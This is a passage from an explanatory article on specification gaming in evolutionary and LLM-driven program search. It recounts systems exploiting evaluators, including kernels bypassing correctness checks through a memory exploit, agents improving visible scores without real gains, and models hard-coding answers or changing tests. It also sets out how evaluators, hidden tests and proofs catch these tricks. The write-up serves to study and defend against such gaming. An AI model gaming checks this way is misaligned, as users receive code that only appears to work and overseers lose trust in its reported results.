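| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking the length would rule out the empty list but still allow 1, 1, 1. A correct test has to check both the order and the numbers themselves.

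The same collection describes many other cases, including these:

| What the researchers wanted | What the score measured | What evolution produced |
|---|---|---|
| Output that matches a stored file | Difference from the file | A program that deleted the stored files, after which it and the other programs got perfect scores |
| Programs that don't run for too long | Processor time | Programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time |
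| Smooth braking for landing aircraft | Forces in a simulator | Forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero |
| A good optical system | Performance within the formal specifications | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| A creature that jumps | Height reached by its lowest block | A tall creature that somersaulted without jumping |

The simulator had a bug, but the lens design met every written requirement. The file deletion also shows that GP's strict limit on operations makes it only as safe as the operations it allows.

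Fixing one loophole can expose another. In the jumping experiment, the score originally measured the height of the creature's centre of gravity, which rewarded tall creatures that didn't move. The measure in the table was an attempt to fix that. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution produced one with all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, evolution produced another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

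Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs. Programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test and later copied themselves faster. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

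### Specification gaming with language models

The best-known case in LLM-guided search comes from Sakana AI, which later built ShinkaEvolve. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system that evolves kernels, small programs that run on GPUs. The researchers reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over PyTorch across 250 tasks, with a speed-up of 381 times for one operation, and released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

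Outside analysts couldn't confirm the speed-ups. According to Sakana's statement, quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised and strengthened its tests. Before publication, the team had found a different exploit, in which kernels reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the affected results, but it had missed the memory exploit.

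Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, later measured how much loopholes could affect such results. Their system averaged a 3.13-fold speed-up on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of GPU problems. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Because they excluded whole tasks, some of the discarded speed-ups may have been real, but others were plainly false, with apparent gains of 50 to 120 times.

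Some KernelBench tasks were flawed because their correct outputs were very close to zero. If the right answers are all about 0.001 and the test allows an error of 0.01, a program that always returns 0 will pass. The FM Agent paper reduced the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would catch that program.

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit a similar weakness when working on mathematical problems. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can check its value at only a limited number of points, so a function can pass the check and still be negative elsewhere. For example, x(x − 1) is zero or positive at every whole number but −0.25 at x = 0.5. AlphaEvolve also exploited evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

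Gaming seems to be common in newer systems too. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), tested agents with one set of evaluations they could see and another they couldn't. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score without improving performance on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the figure was 46.8%. The overall rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This definition of gaming is broad, since it includes programs that merely overfitted to the visible tests, but in either case the higher score didn't mean better code for the user.

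Badly specified tasks make the problem worse. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more gaming on problems where the description was ambiguous or the tests contradicted it. In some of these, several answers fitted the description but the tests accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily, so a model could hardly pass without hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests. Some of that gaming is therefore evidence of faulty tests more than of a tendency in the models to cheat.

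### How to check an evaluator's results

Hidden tests are the simplest check. They can expose programs that fit only the visible examples, as they did in Pelleriti and colleagues' contest-problem runs. But they don't help if they share a flaw with the visible tests. A thousand hidden sorting tests that check only the order would all accept a program that always returns an empty list. Hidden tests also lose their value if the designer keeps changing the search until its programs pass them.

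A more rigorous evaluator can close some mathematical loopholes. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and its slope there is never steeper than 1. If the evaluator checks only the two ends, every other point is within 0.5 of one of them, so the function can fall at most 0.5 below its value at the nearer end. Requiring a value of at least 0.5 at both ends guarantees that the function is never negative. The function x(x − 1) is 0 at both ends and negative between them, so this stricter test correctly rejects it. The test also rejects some valid functions, but checking more points reduces that problem. Exact arithmetic closes loopholes that depend on rounding. If an evaluator lets circles overlap by a billionth, a search can use that overlap to gain a little. With exact fractions, the evaluator doesn't need to allow any overlap.

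Another option is to recalculate the result with a different method. Cruz-Benito and colleagues found that their fast estimator gave a distance of up to 14 for a quantum code whose true distance was 2, even after 1.5 million trials, while an exact method found the right answer in under a second. Georgiev and colleagues made a similar check on their Kakeya sets. For one three-dimensional construction, the number of points is

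p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8,

where p is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53, and counting the points in the set one by one also gives 53. Agreement for several primes doesn't prove the formula, but it would expose most mistakes.

Some results are physically impossible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits and includes a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed makes sense. For instance, if a chip can read three terabytes of memory per second, a program that has to read three gigabytes needs at least a thousandth of a second. If it seems to finish in a tenth of that time, it can't have read all the data.

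Human reviewers can spot violations of rules that nobody thought to write down. In one project described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an evolutionary algorithm inferred the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and its layouts scored very well on a standard geological measure. An expert saw that they were chaotic piles of rock that no geologist would accept. But reviewing Sakana's 30,000 kernels at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

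Reviewing only the winners takes less time. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compared its system with Sakana's archive, starting with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. It rejected any kernel that gamed the test or only called PyTorch, then moved on to the next fastest.

Language models can do some of the reviewing, but they make many mistakes. Lange, Sun and colleagues used three model-based reviewers, which were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on both good and bad kernels, and 10 kernels out of 100 are bad. It will catch eight of the bad ones, miss two, and wrongly reject 18 good ones. That is accurate enough to choose which kernels to test first, as the team did, but not for a final check.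 Asking agents to criticise their own work had mixed results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Self-criticism reduced gaming on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, made no consistent difference on ALE-Bench, and increased gaming in some settings.

### What a proof leaves open

A test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover every input that a specification allows. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoICE*, put a proof checker inside an evolutionary loop:

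1. A language model reads a request in English and writes several C programs.
2. It adds a formal specification to each program, stating what the code requires and what it guarantees.
3. A verifier gives a program one point if it passes a basic check and another if it can prove that the code meets the specification.
4. If no program has both points, the model combines and revises the better ones, using the verifier's error messages.

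In its best result on a set of 68 small problems, this loop produced a verified program in 90.36% of attempts, compared with 85.36% for the best competing method.

One of the tasks was to find the largest number in an array. The specification must guarantee that the result is at least as large as every number in the array and that the result is itself in the array. Without the second guarantee, a function that always returns the largest integer the computer can store could be proved correct, even though it would be useless. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

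A specification can also require too much of the input. The one for this task requires the array to contain at least one number, so the proof doesn't apply to empty arrays. That is reasonable here, but if a specification requires something impossible, the proof covers no inputs.

AutoICE prompts the model to keep the code and specification consistent with the request, but the score measures only whether the verifier accepts them. Since weak guarantees are usually easier to prove, selection could favour weak specifications. The 90.36% figure measures how often the code matched the model's own specification, which may not be what the user wanted. A person or an independent test still has to check the specification against the request.

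Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, though on existing software rather than programs produced by a search. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases patched them before completing the proofs. Formal verification used to take years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

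*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs apply to the libraries' compiled code, so they cover what the processor runs, including any errors the compiler introduced. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but software checks every step, so people need to read only the statement of what the proofs establish.

One such statement is that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a strong guarantee against a common kind of security flaw, and it is easy to specify because it means much the same thing for every library. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. It also doesn't guarantee that the library does its job, so an image library could meet it and still display the wrong picture.

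### Reviewing weights instead of code

A person or a simple tool can search source code for a command that deletes files or calls a forbidden library, and then remove it. A neural network cannot be checked this way, because it has no source text and a shortcut may depend on many weights at once.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives a small example in which researchers evolved networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored most of their inputs, including those that identified the object. Closer analysis showed that the experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order fixed the problem. These networks had almost no connections, which made them much easier to analyse than a large learned algorithm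 such as DiscoRL.

Weights are easier to control than programs in one way, because a network only turns numbers into other numbers. A learned optimiser can't delete a file unless someone connects its output to a command that does. The designer can also limit that output, for instance by capping how far the optimiser moves each weight. Such limits reduce the damage a bad rule can do, but they don't help the designer understand the rule.

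Source code isn't always easy to understand either. Georgiev and colleagues found the programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode hard to interpret, but they could still study the mathematical objects that the programs produced. That is enough if the user only wants the object, but a reusable algorithm needs closer review.

### Have language models made control easier or harder?

In some ways, control has become easier. A GP user who wants a short, readable program has to express that preference as a penalty and decide how much weight to give it, whereas a user of a language model can just ask for one. Reviewers can also understand the model's familiar code more quickly than a bloated GP program. Language models have also made formal proof practical for far more software.

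On the other hand, language models are probably better at finding loopholes. GP finds them by chance, whereas a model can make all the changes an exploit needs in a single edit, and its training data includes many examples of how test code works. METR describes recent models' gaming as increasingly sophisticated. Designers now have more influence over what a program looks like, but they need a stronger evaluator than they would with GP.

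More searching doesn't always lead to more gaming, though. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that improved over many rounds by rewriting their own supporting code. The researchers kept the grade that selected agents separate from the scores that agents worked towards during a task. On GPU problems outside the selection benchmark, later agents gamed the tests less often than earlier ones, even though the grade never measured gaming. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites caused the improvement.
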